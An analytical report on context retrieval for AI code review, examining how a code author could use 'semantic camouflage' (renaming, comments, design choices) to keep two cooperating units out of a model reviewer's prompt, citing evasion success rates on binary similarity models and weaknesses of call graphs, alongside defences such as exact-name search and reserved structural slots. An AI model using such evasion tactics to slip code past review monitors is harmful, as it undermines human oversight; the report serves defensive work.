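BM25, which matches words, scored almost perfectly on LIMIT. When the researchers replaced the items in the small version's profiles with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the score for Qwen3's embeddings fell by 38.9%. Consistent renaming doesn't cause this kind of word mismatch, because the shared key stays identical in both functions.

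Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove in advance which kinds of combination an embedding model will fail on. An author therefore couldn't use their theorem to pick a pair of units at risk, and a team couldn't use it to rule one out.

### Success rates on compiled code

Researchers have tested deliberate disguise on a related task, binary code similarity. Models for this task compare functions in compiled programs, which consist of machine instructions and often lack the original names. Given one function, the model has to find other versions compiled from the same source code.

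Capozzi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Lack of Robustness of Binary Function Similarity Systems*, tested eight of these models as top-*k* searches. Rewrites meant to make a function look unlike its other versions while it kept working succeeded in 95.81% of cases on average. Rewrites meant to make it resemble a chosen group of other functions succeeded in 57.06%. An author who wants to separate two cooperating units has the easier task, since the first unit only has to look unlike the second.

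The testers could query each model without limit and see the similarity score each time, but an outside author of source code usually couldn't. The success rate for rewrites made against one model and then tried on another is more relevant to that author. It averaged 62.11% for the easier aim, but rewrites with the harder aim didn't carry over well.

*Fool Me If You Can* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) found even larger differences between models in recall, the share of matching functions that a model recognises as a match. For one type of rewrite, recall fell from 0.972 to 0.036 for BinShot, but only from 0.897 to 0.861 for Trex and from 0.952 to 0.907 for Genius. Under a different set of rewrites, BinShot was among the more robust models, while Genius's recall fell from 0.952 to 0.272. How well a rewrite hides matching code can therefore depend on both the type of rewrite and the model.

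None of these percentages can be applied directly to source code. The rewrites changed the program's instructions and structure as well as its surface, so semantic camouflage, which changes only names, comments and layout, could succeed less often. But the tests also began with two versions of the same function, which a good model places very close together. Two cooperating units may start much further apart, in which case a smaller change is enough.

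### Who has the advantage?

The author succeeds if the reviewer fails to put even one cooperating pair in the same prompt. If the reviewer brought together 90% of such pairs and the misses were independent, the chance of missing at least one of ten pairs would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real misses aren't independent, because the same retriever handles every pair, and few pairs would be worth hiding. Still, a retriever that performs well on average can be a poor defence against an author who chooses which pair to hide.

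The rest of the repository also helps the author. Unrelated functions with clear names and comments can take places in the prompt that the two units might otherwise fill, and the author doesn't have to write any of them.

Several things make the author's job harder, though how much most of them matter is a judgement, because nobody has measured them directly. The biggest is probably that the author doesn't know which embedding model, cutting rules and *k* the team uses. The results on compiled code suggest that this uncertainty makes the attempt much harder but not hopeless. A tool that showed similarity scores to anyone who submitted code would remove much of this protection.

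The names also have to look natural to people. A colleague who finds a cleanup job with a name about colours may ask why, so the disguise can draw attention to the code. This limits the author to names that fit what the function visibly does, and such names tend to keep the function near related code in embedding space.

Some names are hard or impossible for the author to change. The cleanup job reads `days` from a time difference, and Python's standard library defines that name. If two cooperating units share a project type, the author can rename it only by editing every other place that uses it, which produces a large and conspicuous diff. These shared names help the reviewer less when they are common, because a type that 2,000 functions use raises the similarity of all 2,000.

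The separation also has to last. Tools recompute the vectors of edited code, so a colleague who adds a comment to either function may undo the disguise without noticing. If the team changes its embedding model, every cosine similarity changes. Keeping the pair apart for a single review is much easier than keeping it apart through two years of edits.

A larger context budget makes the two units more likely to appear in the same prompt. In the invented repository of 10,000 units, a prompt with 50 places would include the partner at rank 36. The number of pairs in each prompt also grows roughly with the square of *k*, so a third unit becomes much more likely to bring in both. However, a longer prompt includes more irrelevant code, which can make the review worse.

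An author could quite plausibly keep a chosen pair of units out of the same prompt when the reviewer uses only embeddings and a small *k*. The best evidence is that the similarity methods Le-Anh and colleagues tested on ordinary code missed nearly half of a function's dependencies. An author who can choose among several designs may need to do little more than pick one where the two units already look different.

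There is less evidence that renaming could separate a pair the retriever would otherwise find. Experiments have shown that vectors move and ranks can fall sharply, but only for programs that do the same job or for searches in English, so extending these results to cooperating units is an inference. Testing it would require measuring the partner's rank from every relevant seed, before and after a consistent renaming, in a repository of realistic size.

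## Does following calls and data flow find what similarity misses?

Following calls and data flow can find cooperating code that similarity search misses, because a link between two functions doesn't depend on how alike they look. But following calls alone probably wouldn't connect the settings form to the cleanup job. Following data would connect them only if the tool could detect that both use the same stored value. Existing tools also miss many links in ordinary Python and JavaScript, and a complete set of links would often be too large for a prompt.

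### From the settings form to the cleanup job

In a call graph, each function is a node, and an edge from *a* to *b* means that *a* may call *b* when the program runs. A static call graph comes from reading the source code without running it.

The hard part of following calls is working out which function each one refers to. *PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that does this for Python. It first works out which functions each variable, parameter or imported name may stand for. In the paper's example, the method `apply` runs the function passed to it as `func`. The program passes it `encrypt` and `decrypt`, so the tool records that `func` may stand for either and adds calls from `apply` to both. It treats an imported name as another name for the original function.

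In the toy pair, `save_retention` calls only `form.get` and `int`, and `nightly_cleanup` calls only `f.delete`, so no edge joins the two. Suppose a web handler calls the first function, a job runner calls the second, and the program's main function starts both the handler and the runner. The shortest path between the pair then has four steps, two up to the main function and two down. A test that calls both functions would shorten the path to two steps.

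Data gives a more direct route. A definition-use link runs from a place where the program sets a value to a place where it reads that value. Four lines of the toy pair matter here:

```python
# in save_retention
store["retention_days"] = int(form.get("days") or 0)   # A

# in nightly_cleanup
limit = store["retention_days"]                        # B
if (today - f.created).days >= limit:                  # C
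    f.delete()                                         # D
```

Line A sets the value that B reads, and B sets `limit`, which C reads. D has a control dependence on C, meaning that C determines whether D runs.

Program slicing follows chains of these links. The backward slice from a statement *n* contains every statement that could affect it:

$$\text{slice}(n)=\{m : m\rightarrow^{*} n\},$$

where *m* →* *n* means that some chain of data and control dependences leads from *m* to *n*. The backward slice from D includes C, B and A, so someone asking why a file disappeared would reach the settings form. A forward slice runs the other way and suits a review that starts from a change. From A, it reaches B, C and D. If the tool then puts each whole function in the prompt, the reviewer sees both the comment about blank fields and the line that deletes files.

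All of this depends on the link from A to B. Both functions receive `store` as an argument, so the tool has to follow it back through their callers to where the program creates it. If the web handler and the job runner are separate processes and `store` wraps a database, the two processes share no object in memory for the tool to find.

A cruder method links every use of the same attribute name, whatever object it belongs to. Salis and colleagues avoid this "field-based" approach because it creates false links between unrelated classes. It would work well for `retention_days`, which few other functions are likely to use, but a key such as `name` could link hundreds of unrelated functions.

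Tao and colleagues compared 33 graph-based retrievers for code generation and found that only six record data flow. They attribute this to the resources needed to build data-flow graphs, the difficulty of following data across functions, and the need for a separate analysis for each programming language.

### What renaming and moving code should change

In principle, consistent renaming changes only the labels on these graphs. A link depends on what a name refers to, and consistent renaming preserves that. If φ takes each function or statement to its renamed version, then

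$$u\rightarrow v \text{ in the original graph} \iff \varphi(u)\rightarrow\varphi(v) \text{ in the renamed graph}.$$

If the author renames `retention_days` to `x7` in both functions, line A still sets the value that line B reads. Comments have no effect because they aren't part of the graph of calls and data flow. The same edits can rotate an embedding vector by anywhere from a few degrees to 45.

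Moving a function to another file changes its path and the import statements that mention it. An accurate tool resolves the new imports to the same function, so its call and data-flow links stay the same. Only the link between the function and the file that contains it changes.

Actual tools only partly achieve this. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) wrote 27 small modules to test Joern, a program analyser. Capitalising the first letter of a class name could change whether Joern linked a call that creates an object of that class. Joern also linked a function used as a parameter's default value when the function was defined in the same file, but missed it when it was defined in another module.

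So renaming a class or moving a function can change the graph that a real tool builds. These are faults in one tool, and its developers could fix them. A team can check its own tool for similar faults by renaming and moving code in a copy of the repository, then comparing the copy's graph with the original's.

### Searching a graph of the repository

*RANGER* (Shah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested graph-based retrieval on Python repositories. The tool parses each file separately, leaving a placeholder for every import, then replaces each placeholder with a link to the imported function, class or module elsewhere in the repository. The graph records what each file contains, which classes inherit from which, and what each piece of code uses. When a query names a piece of code, a language model turns the query into a database search that looks up the links directly.

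One test used RepoBench, where the task is to find the snippet from another file that best helps predict the next line of code. The test covered 430 repositories. When UniXcoder ranked the candidates, the right snippet was in the top five in 54.5% of cases with the graph and 43.5% with the baseline. When Qwen3-8B, a much larger model, ranked them, the figures were 54.7% and 49.4%.

The baseline took its candidates from the file's import statements, so this test doesn't compare the graph with an embedding search of the whole repository. But the choice of ranking model changed the baseline's results by six points and barely changed the graph's. Perhaps the graph returned so few candidates that their order hardly mattered.

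Another test measured how well models complete code that depends on other files. DeepSeek-Coder-7B got 28.6% of completions exactly right with BM25 alone and 36.3% with the graph added. Some of the gain may come from having more context, though BM25 plus the graph still scored 34.0% when Shah and colleagues limited the retrieved context to 4,096 tokens.

Graph retrieval did well in both tests, but the unfinished code in each probably makes direct use of the code that had to be found. The toy pair is harder to link. RANGER's graph has nodes for functions, classes, class fields and global variables but not for dictionary keys, so it probably wouldn't connect the settings form to the cleanup job through `retention_days`.

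### Giving the model the graph itself

Even after retrieval succeeds, renaming could still cause errors in the reviewing model, because its input also includes names. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025) presents CGBridge, a system designed to reduce this problem. A separate neural network processes a graph of the code's syntax, control flow and data flow, and a trained module converts the result into extra input vectors for the language model, which stays unchanged.

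The researchers replaced function names and internal variable names in Python functions with random strings, and asked models to summarise the functions before and after the change. A language model scored the summaries from 0 to 4.

| Set-up | 1.5B model, original | 1.5B model, renamed | Change | 7B model, original | 7B model, renamed | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain model | 2.70 | 2.59 | −4.1% | 2.78 | 2.71 | −2.5% |
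| Fine-tuned on text | 2.85 | 2.36 | −17.2% | 2.83 | 2.40 | −15.2% |
| Graph written out as text | 2.66 | 1.90 | −28.6% | 2.96 | 2.13 | −28.4% |
| CGBridge | 3.18 | 3.13 | −1.6% | 3.23 | 3.22 | −0.3% |

The text-only 7B model lost 15.2% after fine-tuning, while CGBridge lost 1.6% with the smaller model and 0.3% with the larger one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the graph helps the model follow the program's logic rather than its names. But the 7B model without fine-tuning lost only 2.5%, so much of the difference comes from fine-tuning, which seems to have made the text-only model rely more on names. CGBridge's extra module was also trained for this task but didn't develop the same dependence.

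Pasting a graph into the prompt was the worst option after renaming, possibly because a graph written out as text repeats the meaningless names many times.

This test measured summarisation, not retrieval, because the model was given the function it had to describe. CGBridge might help a reviewer understand a renamed cleanup job better, but only if the retriever had already found it.

### Where links go missing

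Static analysis often can't tell which function a call will reach. With dynamic dispatch, the program chooses the function at run time, so `f.delete()` might run one method for files on a local disk and another for files in cloud storage. With reflection, the program looks up a function or attribute by name. PyCG ignores the effects of Python's `getattr` and `setattr`, which use reflection, and of `eval`, which runs text as code.

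A program can also build a name while it runs. Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs*, give the example `obj["My" + "Phone"]()`, which calls the function stored under `MyPhone`. The analyser they studied missed this call. Once the researchers had added descriptions of JavaScript's built-in functions, names computed at run time were the largest cause of missing calls in a set of web applications, at 70%.

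Developers use these features for ordinary reasons, such as supporting plug-ins. Replacing a direct call with a dynamic one is more than semantic camouflage, because it changes how the program makes the call, and the change appears in the diff. A good tool can list the calls it couldn't resolve, so the reviewer knows where the graph is incomplete.

Program-analysis researchers have long accepted such gaps. In 2015, Livshits and colleagues published a statement on "soundiness", their word for analysing most of a language but deliberately leaving out some hard features. As Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski summarise it, practical whole-program analyses are incomplete by design, and evaluations should compare their results with what programs do when they run.

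### How many calls do the tools find?

A call graph's recall is the share of actual calls it includes. Researchers measure it against a graph made by hand or calls recorded while the program runs. The table gives results from Salis and colleagues, *DyPyBench* (2024), *NoCFG* (2021) and *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023), which presents the tool JARVIS. The JavaScript figure comes from earlier work cited in *Call Me Maybe* (Bhuiyan, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2025).

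| Language | Tool | Compared with | Calls found |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Python | PyCG | Hand-made graphs of 5 packages | 70% |
| Python | PyCG | Calls recorded in 39 projects | 49% |
| Python | NoCFG | Calls recorded in 5 projects | 89% |
| Python | JARVIS | Recorded calls and manual inspection, two settings | 82% and 66% |
| JavaScript | WALA | Earlier work | 62% |

The 49% makes PyCG look worse for code review than it is. Of the called functions missing from PyCG's graphs, 59% were methods of Python's built-in types, such as the string method `strip`. These aren't in the repository, so a reviewer doesn't need to retrieve them. About 12% of the mismatches arose because the two tools gave the same function different names.

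The 70% is uncertain too, because the hand-made graphs are incomplete. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski ran two of the five packages and recorded the direct calls between their functions. The hand-made graphs lacked 34 of the 145 calls recorded for asciinema, which records terminal sessions, and 21 of the 87 for Sublist3r, which searches for web subdomains. Some of asciinema's missing calls were reads of object properties that implicitly run a function, and the people who made the graph may not have counted these as calls.

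Small test programs make the tools look better. *CPyGraph* (2026) reports that both its own tool and PyCG missed no calls in 103 of 112 short programs, each written to test a particular Python feature.

Bhuiyan and colleagues found that CodeQL, a widely used analyser, identified no target for 60% of JavaScript call sites. They trained a neural network on graphs of whole programs to suggest the missing targets. It ranked the right function first for 42% of the unresolved calls and in the top five for 72%. Renaming might affect the network because names are one of its inputs, but removing all inputs about individual nodes lowered performance by only 13%, so the links between parts of the program seem to matter more.

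### What a few missing links can do

A few missing links can separate large parts of a program. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski followed Joern's links from asciinema's starting points and reached only 11 of its 134 functions. Of the other 123, 113 ran when the researchers used the program. Restoring four missing links made 50 of those 113 reachable. Three of the four came from the code that turns a typed command, such as "play" or "record", into the function that carries it out.

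In Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions that appeared unreachable actually ran. The researchers chose these two programs because Joern and the hand-made graphs disagreed about them, so the figures don't show how often this happens in Python generally.

Missing links near a program's entry point matter less to a reviewer that starts from a changed function and looks at its neighbours. But the four-step path between the toy functions goes through the web handler and the job runner, and frameworks often choose handlers and scheduled jobs at run time. If a tool finds 70% of links and its misses are independent, it has a 49% chance of finding a given two-step path and a 24% chance for a four-step path. These figures are rough because real misses tend to share causes and a second path would improve the odds.

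A missing link is therefore weak evidence that two functions are unrelated. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a rule that changed "unreachable" to "unknown" when a function's name or surroundings suggested that the graph might be incomplete. It corrected 62 of the 113 errors in asciinema but none of the five that concerned possible security problems.

### Links outside the source code

Some links don't appear in the source code as calls or shared variables. The settings form might write to a database table that the cleanup job reads hours later. One service might put a message in a queue for another, or a configuration file might name the function to run. A tool can recover some of these links by matching table names, queue names and file paths, but it needs a separate rule for each kind.

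Links between programming languages are also hard to follow. JARVIS missed functions that programs called through compiled libraries, because it doesn't analyse the compiled code. All the recall figures above are for calls within one language, so they don't show how often tools miss links through databases, queues or configuration.

The XZ Utils backdoor, discovered in March 2024, had important parts outside ordinary source files. XZ Utils is a compression package found on most Linux systems. The attacker hid compiled code in files that looked like test data. A build script extracted it and added it to the library, and part of that script was in the release archives but not in the public repository. A call graph of the library's C code wouldn't have connected these parts. A reviewer would have had to compare the release with the repository and trace which files the build script read.

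### Too many neighbours

Even a perfect graph leaves the problem of choosing what to put in the prompt. Suppose every code unit has eight neighbours, none of them shared. Then the number of units within two or three steps of the seed is

$$8+8^2=72,\qquad 8+8^2+8^3=584.$$

At 300 tokens per unit, that is 21,600 tokens for two steps and 175,200 for three. The call path between the toy functions takes four steps, which would bring in 4,680 units, or about 1.4 million tokens. Shared neighbours would reduce these numbers, while widely used functions would increase them. If 2,000 functions call the same logging function, all of them are within two steps of each other.

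The tool therefore has to rank or discard some of the units it finds. According to Tao and colleagues, graph-based retrievers commonly find their starting points by matching words or meaning, follow links from there, then prune the results.

RANGER uses similarity when a query is in plain English and doesn't name code. It ranks a node's neighbours by their cosine similarity to the query, adds the best ones to its search and has a slower model score them. Neighbours it leaves out can return in later rounds. On one set of queries, this put 91.1% of the right functions in the top ten, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary search with Qwen3-8B embeddings. On another set, of 100 queries, the figures were 89% and 85%. Shah and colleagues attribute the gains to the slower model, so these results provide little evidence about the value of following links.

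Ranking the graph's results by similarity brings back part of the original weakness. The graph may find the cleanup job, but the ranking may then drop it because its wording differs from the settings form's. Wen and colleagues' results on vulnerabilities suggest the same problem, since similarity barely did better than chance at picking the relevant functions from a list of callers and callees.

Rewrites should do less damage here than in a search of the whole repository because fewer units are ranked. In the earlier bell-curve illustration, the worst rewrite lowered the partner's cosine to 0.32 and its rank to about 4,208 in a repository of 10,000 other units. Among 72 graph neighbours with the same spread of scores, it would rank about 31st, which is still too low for a prompt with room for only five units. The actual rank could be worse, because a function's neighbours probably resemble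 it more than average code does.

A tool could also rank by the links themselves, putting shorter paths first or putting data links that few functions share ahead of common ones. If only the settings form and the cleanup job use `retention_days`, the second rule would put the cleanup job near the top of the form's list, even after consistent renaming. None of these experiments tested such a rule, and it would work only if the tool had already found the data link.

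## Does combining keyword, embedding and structural retrieval close the gap?

Combining these methods probably closes much of the gap, as long as similar wording can't outweigh the other evidence. Adding keyword ranking to an embedding search helps less than one might expect, because both depend on names and comments that the code's author chose. An exact search for a name that two functions share is more dependable, and it would lead from the settings form to the cleanup job. No published experiment seems to test such a combination on pieces of code that work together, so much of this answer is based on formulas and experiments on related tasks.

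### Ranking by shared words

BM25 scores a code unit by the words it shares with the query. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, set out the theory behind it. In a common form, the score of unit *u* for query *q* is

$$\text{BM25}(q,u)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,u)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,u)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|u|}{L}\right)},$$

$$\text{IDF}(w)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n(w)+0.5}{n(w)+0.5}\right).$$

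Here *f*(*w*, *u*) is the number of times word *w* occurs in unit *u*, |*u*| is the unit's length in words, and *L* is the average length. *N* is the number of units in the repository, and *n*(*w*) is the number that contain the word. The constant *k*₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, limits how much repetition adds to the score, and *b*, usually 0.75, corrects for length. If a word occurs once in a unit of average length, the fraction equals 1 and the word adds its IDF, which is high for rare words.

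Suppose the file-storage service has 10,000 code units. One of them, `save_quota`, stores a disk space limit. Like `save_retention`, it has a comment about blank fields. The table shows what each shared word adds when `save_retention` is the query. The counts are invented, and each word counts once.

| Word | Units that contain it | Added to `nightly_cleanup` | Added to `save_quota` |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
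| `retention_days` | 2 | 8.29 | |
| `blank` | 60 | | 5.11 |
| `days` | 200 | 3.91 | |
| `field` | 300 | | 3.51 |
| `files` | 400 | 3.22 | |
| `form` | 400 | | 3.22 |
| `store` | 500 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| `int` | 800 | | 2.53 |
| `get` | 2,000 | | 1.61 |
| Total | | 18.4 | 19.0 |

The cleanup job shares a key with `save_retention` that no other function uses, but it still loses narrowly to a function that shares six ordinary words. The comment in `save_retention` partly causes this. Without it, the query would not contain `blank`, `field` and `files`, and the cleanup job would win by 15.2 to 10.3. A helpful comment can therefore make a keyword search worse by matching other helpful comments.

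If the programmers had called the key `value`, a word that might appear in 3,000 units, it would add only 1.20 to the cleanup job's score, for a total of 11.3. Embedding search can fail in the same cases as keyword search because both start from the same words. It would probably do badly here, since such a vague name gives little information about files or customers.

Adding BM25 helps to the extent that it finds pairs the embeddings miss. If each method missed 45% of cooperating pairs, a tool using both would miss about 20% if the misses were independent, and 45% if both methods missed the same pairs. A disguise that affects both methods moves the combined miss rate towards 45%.

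The overlap isn't complete, though. BM25 scored almost perfectly on the invented profiles in LIMIT, where embedding models struggled, because it gives a lot of weight to rare shared words. Many cooperating pairs share a rare word, so BM25 is worth including.

### Searching for one exact name

An exact symbol search returns every unit that contains a given name. A search for `retention_days` doesn't match units that contain `form`, `store` or `int` but not that name. In the invented repository, it returns only the settings form and the cleanup job.

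Consistent renaming doesn't break this search. If the author renames the key to `x7` in both functions, a search for `x7` finds both, along with any other functions that already use `x7`. BM25 doesn't guarantee finding both, because the second function's rank also depends on every other word in the query.

To choose which names to search for, a tool could look up every name in the changed lines, starting with the rarest, and add any unit that shares a name found in at most ten units. For `save_retention`, this rule would add the cleanup job to the prompt, whatever the job's cosine similarity or BM25 score, and would take up one place.

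The search also works outside the main program. It can find `retention_days` in a database script, a configuration file or a web page, where an ordinary call graph has no links. It needs no model and no language-specific parsers.

Keyword search fails when the shared name is common. A search for `value` would return 3,000 units, and the reviewer would again face the problem of ranking them. An editor's "find references" command can narrow the list to uses that refer to the same thing, but it relies on program analysis, so it misses the same links that static tools miss.

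The two sides may also use different names for the same thing. A web page might send `retentionDays` to a Python program that calls it `retention_days`. Ignoring capitals and underscores makes the two names match. If a table maps one name to an unrelated one, the tool has to search twice, first from the settings form to the table and then from the table to the cleanup job. Names that the program builds while it runs may not appear in the text at all.

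Two functions can also depend on each other through a chain of calls without sharing any name. To find such pairs, the tool needs the call graph.

### Merging the lists

A hybrid retriever ends up with several ranked lists and has to produce one. It can't simply add the scores, because a cosine of 0.48 and a BM25 score of 18.4 are on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only ranks:

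$$\text{RRF}(u)=\sum_i\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_i(u)},$$

where *i* runs over the lists that include unit *u*. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, found that this consistently beat each of the search systems it combined. The constant 60 is a convention, and a Technion search run recorded in NIST's *Round 1 results* used the same value to merge two rankings.

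Their tests combined document searches, where a page that several systems rank fairly high is probably relevant. That assumption can fail for code that works together. The formula rewards agreement between lists, but two cooperating pieces of code may have strong structural links and almost no similarity in wording.

The table compares the partner, under different conditions, with an example competitor that ranks 10th in both text lists (embedding and BM25) and has no structural link to the seed.

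| Unit | Embedding rank | BM25 rank | Structural rank | RRF score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Competitor | 10 | 10 | none | 0.0286 |
| Partner, text lists only | 40 | 35 | none | 0.0205 |
| Partner, structural list added | 40 | 35 | 1 | 0.0369 |
| Partner with very different wording | 400 | 400 | 1 | 0.0207 |

The partner loses when only the text lists are used. First place in the structural list adds 1/61, or 0.0164, to its score, which is enough for it to win. But when its text ranks fall to 400, it loses again, even though the structural link is just as strong.

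In that last case, the partner would miss a prompt with five places by a wide margin. If the text lists agree on their order, every unit in their top 36 scores higher than the partner. To reach the top five, the partner would have to rank about 79th or better in both text lists. The structural list makes up for a moderate difference in wording but not for a large one, when the reviewer needs it most.

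Reserving places for structural results is simpler than giving the structural list more weight. With a weight of 2, the structural list's top unit would score at least 2/61, as much as a unit that ranks first in both text lists, so it would rank highly even if neither text list included it.

With five places in the prompt, for example, the tool could reserve two for exact-name matches and graph neighbours and fill the other three from the text lists. A partner that ranks first in the structural list then enters the prompt however low its text rank is, but the fourth and fifth text results drop out.

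The tool must rank candidates for the reserved places by their links, not by similarity. For example, it could put code that shares rare names first, then direct callers and callees, then code connected by longer paths. A function with 30 callers would still have far more candidates than two reserved places can hold, so reserving places helps only when the structural ranking is reasonably good.

A rough calculation shows what they could achieve. In the example from the second section, a disguise lowered the pair recall of a similarity search from 55% to 40%. Suppose the reserved places bring together 70% of cooperating pairs whatever their names, and suppose these misses are independent of the text search. Pair recall would then be

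$$1-0.45\times0.30=86.5\%\quad\text{before, and}\quad 1-0.60\times0.30=82\%\quad\text{after.}$$

The disguise would cause a loss of 4.5 points instead of 15. The 70% is an assumption, and it could be much too high for repositories where static tools miss many links. The calculation also ignores the text results that lose their places. Still, even an imperfect structural search makes names matter much less if names don't affect which links it finds.

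### Rewriting code before the search

Improving the text that the embedding model receives can also help. In SACL, model-written descriptions partly made up for missing names, but a tool would have to add them before the first search to help find units it would otherwise miss.

Embedding written descriptions of the code might help match the toy pair. A model could describe one function as saving how long the service keeps a customer's files and the other as deleting files that are too old, and the embeddings of those sentences are probably closer than those of the code. But the model also relies on names and comments, so a misleading name may make the description wrong too.

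Normalising code means rewriting it all in a common style before embedding. Li, Zhou and Shen (2024) used a language model for this in *Rewriting the Code*, and Gurioli and colleagues took that method as the baseline for restyled code, pseudocode and plain English. In their example of the three forms, only the English description drops the function's original name, so restyling alone may leave a misleading name in place.

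Rewriting everything in English lowered the average score of a small Qwen3 embedding model, but all of the loss came from two benchmarks with English queries. On the two with code queries, scores rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and from 0.31 to 0.34. A reviewer that starts from a changed function also searches with code, so this normalisation may be more useful to it than we would expect from the average.

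The gain depends on which model does the rewriting. When a DeepSeek model rewrote the code instead of a Qwen one, the same Qwen3 embeddings scored 0.81 on the first of those benchmarks, below the 0.84 they scored without rewriting. Gurioli and colleagues suggest measuring the change in token entropy, roughly how varied the words are, to decide whether to rewrite. Across three rewriting models, the correlation between this change and the gain in retrieval ranged from 0.27 to 0.59. The measure could help a team choose a method, but it can't predict whether a particular function will become easier to find.

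Rewriting code in English is practical. On one H100 graphics processor, rewriting about 38,000 snippets took 16.5 hours, and each search took roughly another 0.7 seconds. Gurioli and colleagues warn that a rewrite can silently change what the code appears to do, and recommend keeping a link to the original. A reviewer should use the rewrite only for searching and put the original code in the prompt.

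Normalisation can't supply a link that the text doesn't contain. Even perfect descriptions of the two functions would describe different jobs. Normalisation could also make the pair harder to find, because an English summary may leave out `retention_days`, and replacing names with `v1` and `v2` would certainly remove it. A tool that normalises its code therefore needs to keep an index of the original names for exact search.

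### Giving the reranker a better list

A reranker can't recover a unit that no search has found, but it can choose from a longer and more varied list. If the tool gave it 50 text results, 10 exact-name matches and 20 graph neighbours, the reranker would need 80 runs for each seed.

The reserved places are still needed, because many rerankers are trained to score how well a text answers a query, and the cleanup job doesn't answer anything in the settings form. A reranker trained on examples of dependence, like Le-Anh and colleagues' retriever, would suit the task better. Until a team has tested its reranker on cooperating units, it's safer to let the reranker fill only the unreserved places.

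### What retrieved context did for reviewers

Retrieving the right code is useful only if it helps the reviewer find more faults. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, a study of C++ review at a company with nearly 400 million daily users, lists capturing relevant context as the first of four challenges. AACR-Bench provides the best evidence on whether simple retrieval can capture that context, and the results aren't encouraging.

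Zhang and colleagues tested five language models in four set-ups. In one, the models received only the changed lines and the pull request's title and description. In two others, they also received three pieces of code, retrieved with BM25 in one and Qwen3-Embedding-8B in the other. In the last, Claude Code, an agent that can run commands and read files, gathered its own context.

The table gives the percentage of the 233 repository-level issues that each model found.

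| Model | No code context | BM25 | Embeddings | Agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 38.6 | 38.6 | 40.8 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.9 | 34.3 | 33.1 | 8.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 17.6 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 17.6 | 19.3 | 18.5 | 5.9 |

Neither BM25 nor embedding search helped overall. The five models found 366 issues in total without extra code, 354 with BM25 and 353 with embeddings. Claude found five more issues with embeddings, but that could easily be chance.

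A model can find 43% of these issues without being given any other code, partly because "repository-wide context" includes the pull request's title and description, which every set-up provided. All five tested models also helped to write the reference comments, so they may be good at predicting issues that they or similar models raised before.

Zhang and colleagues also report that, across all 1,505 issues, BM25 context cut Claude's F1 score by 31%, from 14.46 to 9.98. The drop looks like a labelling error. The paper gives separate recall figures for issues that need the diff, the file or the repository, and their average, weighted by the number of issues, is 43.6% for Claude with BM25. The main results list 35.75% for Claude and 43.59% for GPT-5.2. The BM25 rows for all five models match the separate figures only if the model names are rearranged. With that correction, Claude's F1 with BM25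 is 14.64, slightly higher than without context, and neither text search changes any model's F1 by as much as one point.

The experiment doesn't show whether the three retrieved pieces included the code that mattered. The retriever may have missed it, or the model may have received it and still overlooked the issue. One published case suggests how irrelevant the results can be. The change was to a Russian translation file, and BM25 returned two import lines and a function that handles key presses. The model correctly commented on an inconsistent key name, but it needed only the diff to do so.

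### Agents that search for themselves

An agent could avoid many of these failures by searching for `retention_days` itself. In AACR-Bench, though, the agent made far fewer comments than the other set-ups. With Claude, it made about 0.09 comments per block of changed code, compared with 1.7 without code context. About 40% of the agent's comments matched a known issue, up from 8.7%, but it found 10.1% of all issues, down from 42.9%. Claude's F1 score rose from 14.5 to 16.1. The other four models scored 4.6 to 6.8 as agents, compared with 9.7 to 16.0 without code context.

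The comparison gives little evidence about the value of searching, because the agent also had different instructions. It had to report only issues it was certain about, leave out general concerns about code quality, and have further agents check each finding. The prompt for the other set-ups explicitly asked for comments on maintainability and readability, which make up 626 of the 1,505 reference comments. An agent that followed its instructions would have skipped many of those 626.

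Without an agent, every model found a larger share of the issues visible in the diff than of the repository-level ones. With the agent, four of the five models found a larger share of the repository-level issues. Claude found 13.8% of those and 12.0% of the issues visible in the diff, while DeepSeek found 8.0% and 4.3%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can use repeated searches to gather complex context. This is plausible, but the instructions could produce the same pattern if comments on style usually need only the diff. The agent figures are also unreliable, because Claude's recall at the three levels averages 13.9% rather than the reported 10.1%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may search much better.

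A tool can look up the rare names in the diff before the agent starts and put the results in the agent's first prompt. The agent can then search for the links that this simple rule misses.

### When extra context does harm

Adding search methods tends to produce more results and so a longer prompt, which isn't always better. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When More Retrieval Hurts* using RARe, a system that retrieves past review comments on similar code and shows them to the model as examples. They used Llama 3.1 8B and measured BLEU-4, which scores how many short word sequences a generated review shares with a human-written one.

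| Past reviews in the prompt | Nine languages | Java only |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 5.84 | 5.12 |
| One at random | 11.29 | 10.88 |
| The best match | 12.32 | 12.96 |
| The best three | 11.76 | 11.74 |
| The best five | 10.81 | 10.80 |

One well-chosen example worked best, and five did worse than a single random one. Meng and colleagues think several example reviews give the model conflicting signals about what to criticise and how. A single random example gave most of the improvement, which suggests that the model mainly learned what a review looks like.

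This is weak evidence against retrieving more code, because past reviews are examples to imitate, while the cleanup job is part of the program. BLEU-4 also doesn't measure whether a review finds a real fault, so a correct comment worded differently from the reference would score badly.

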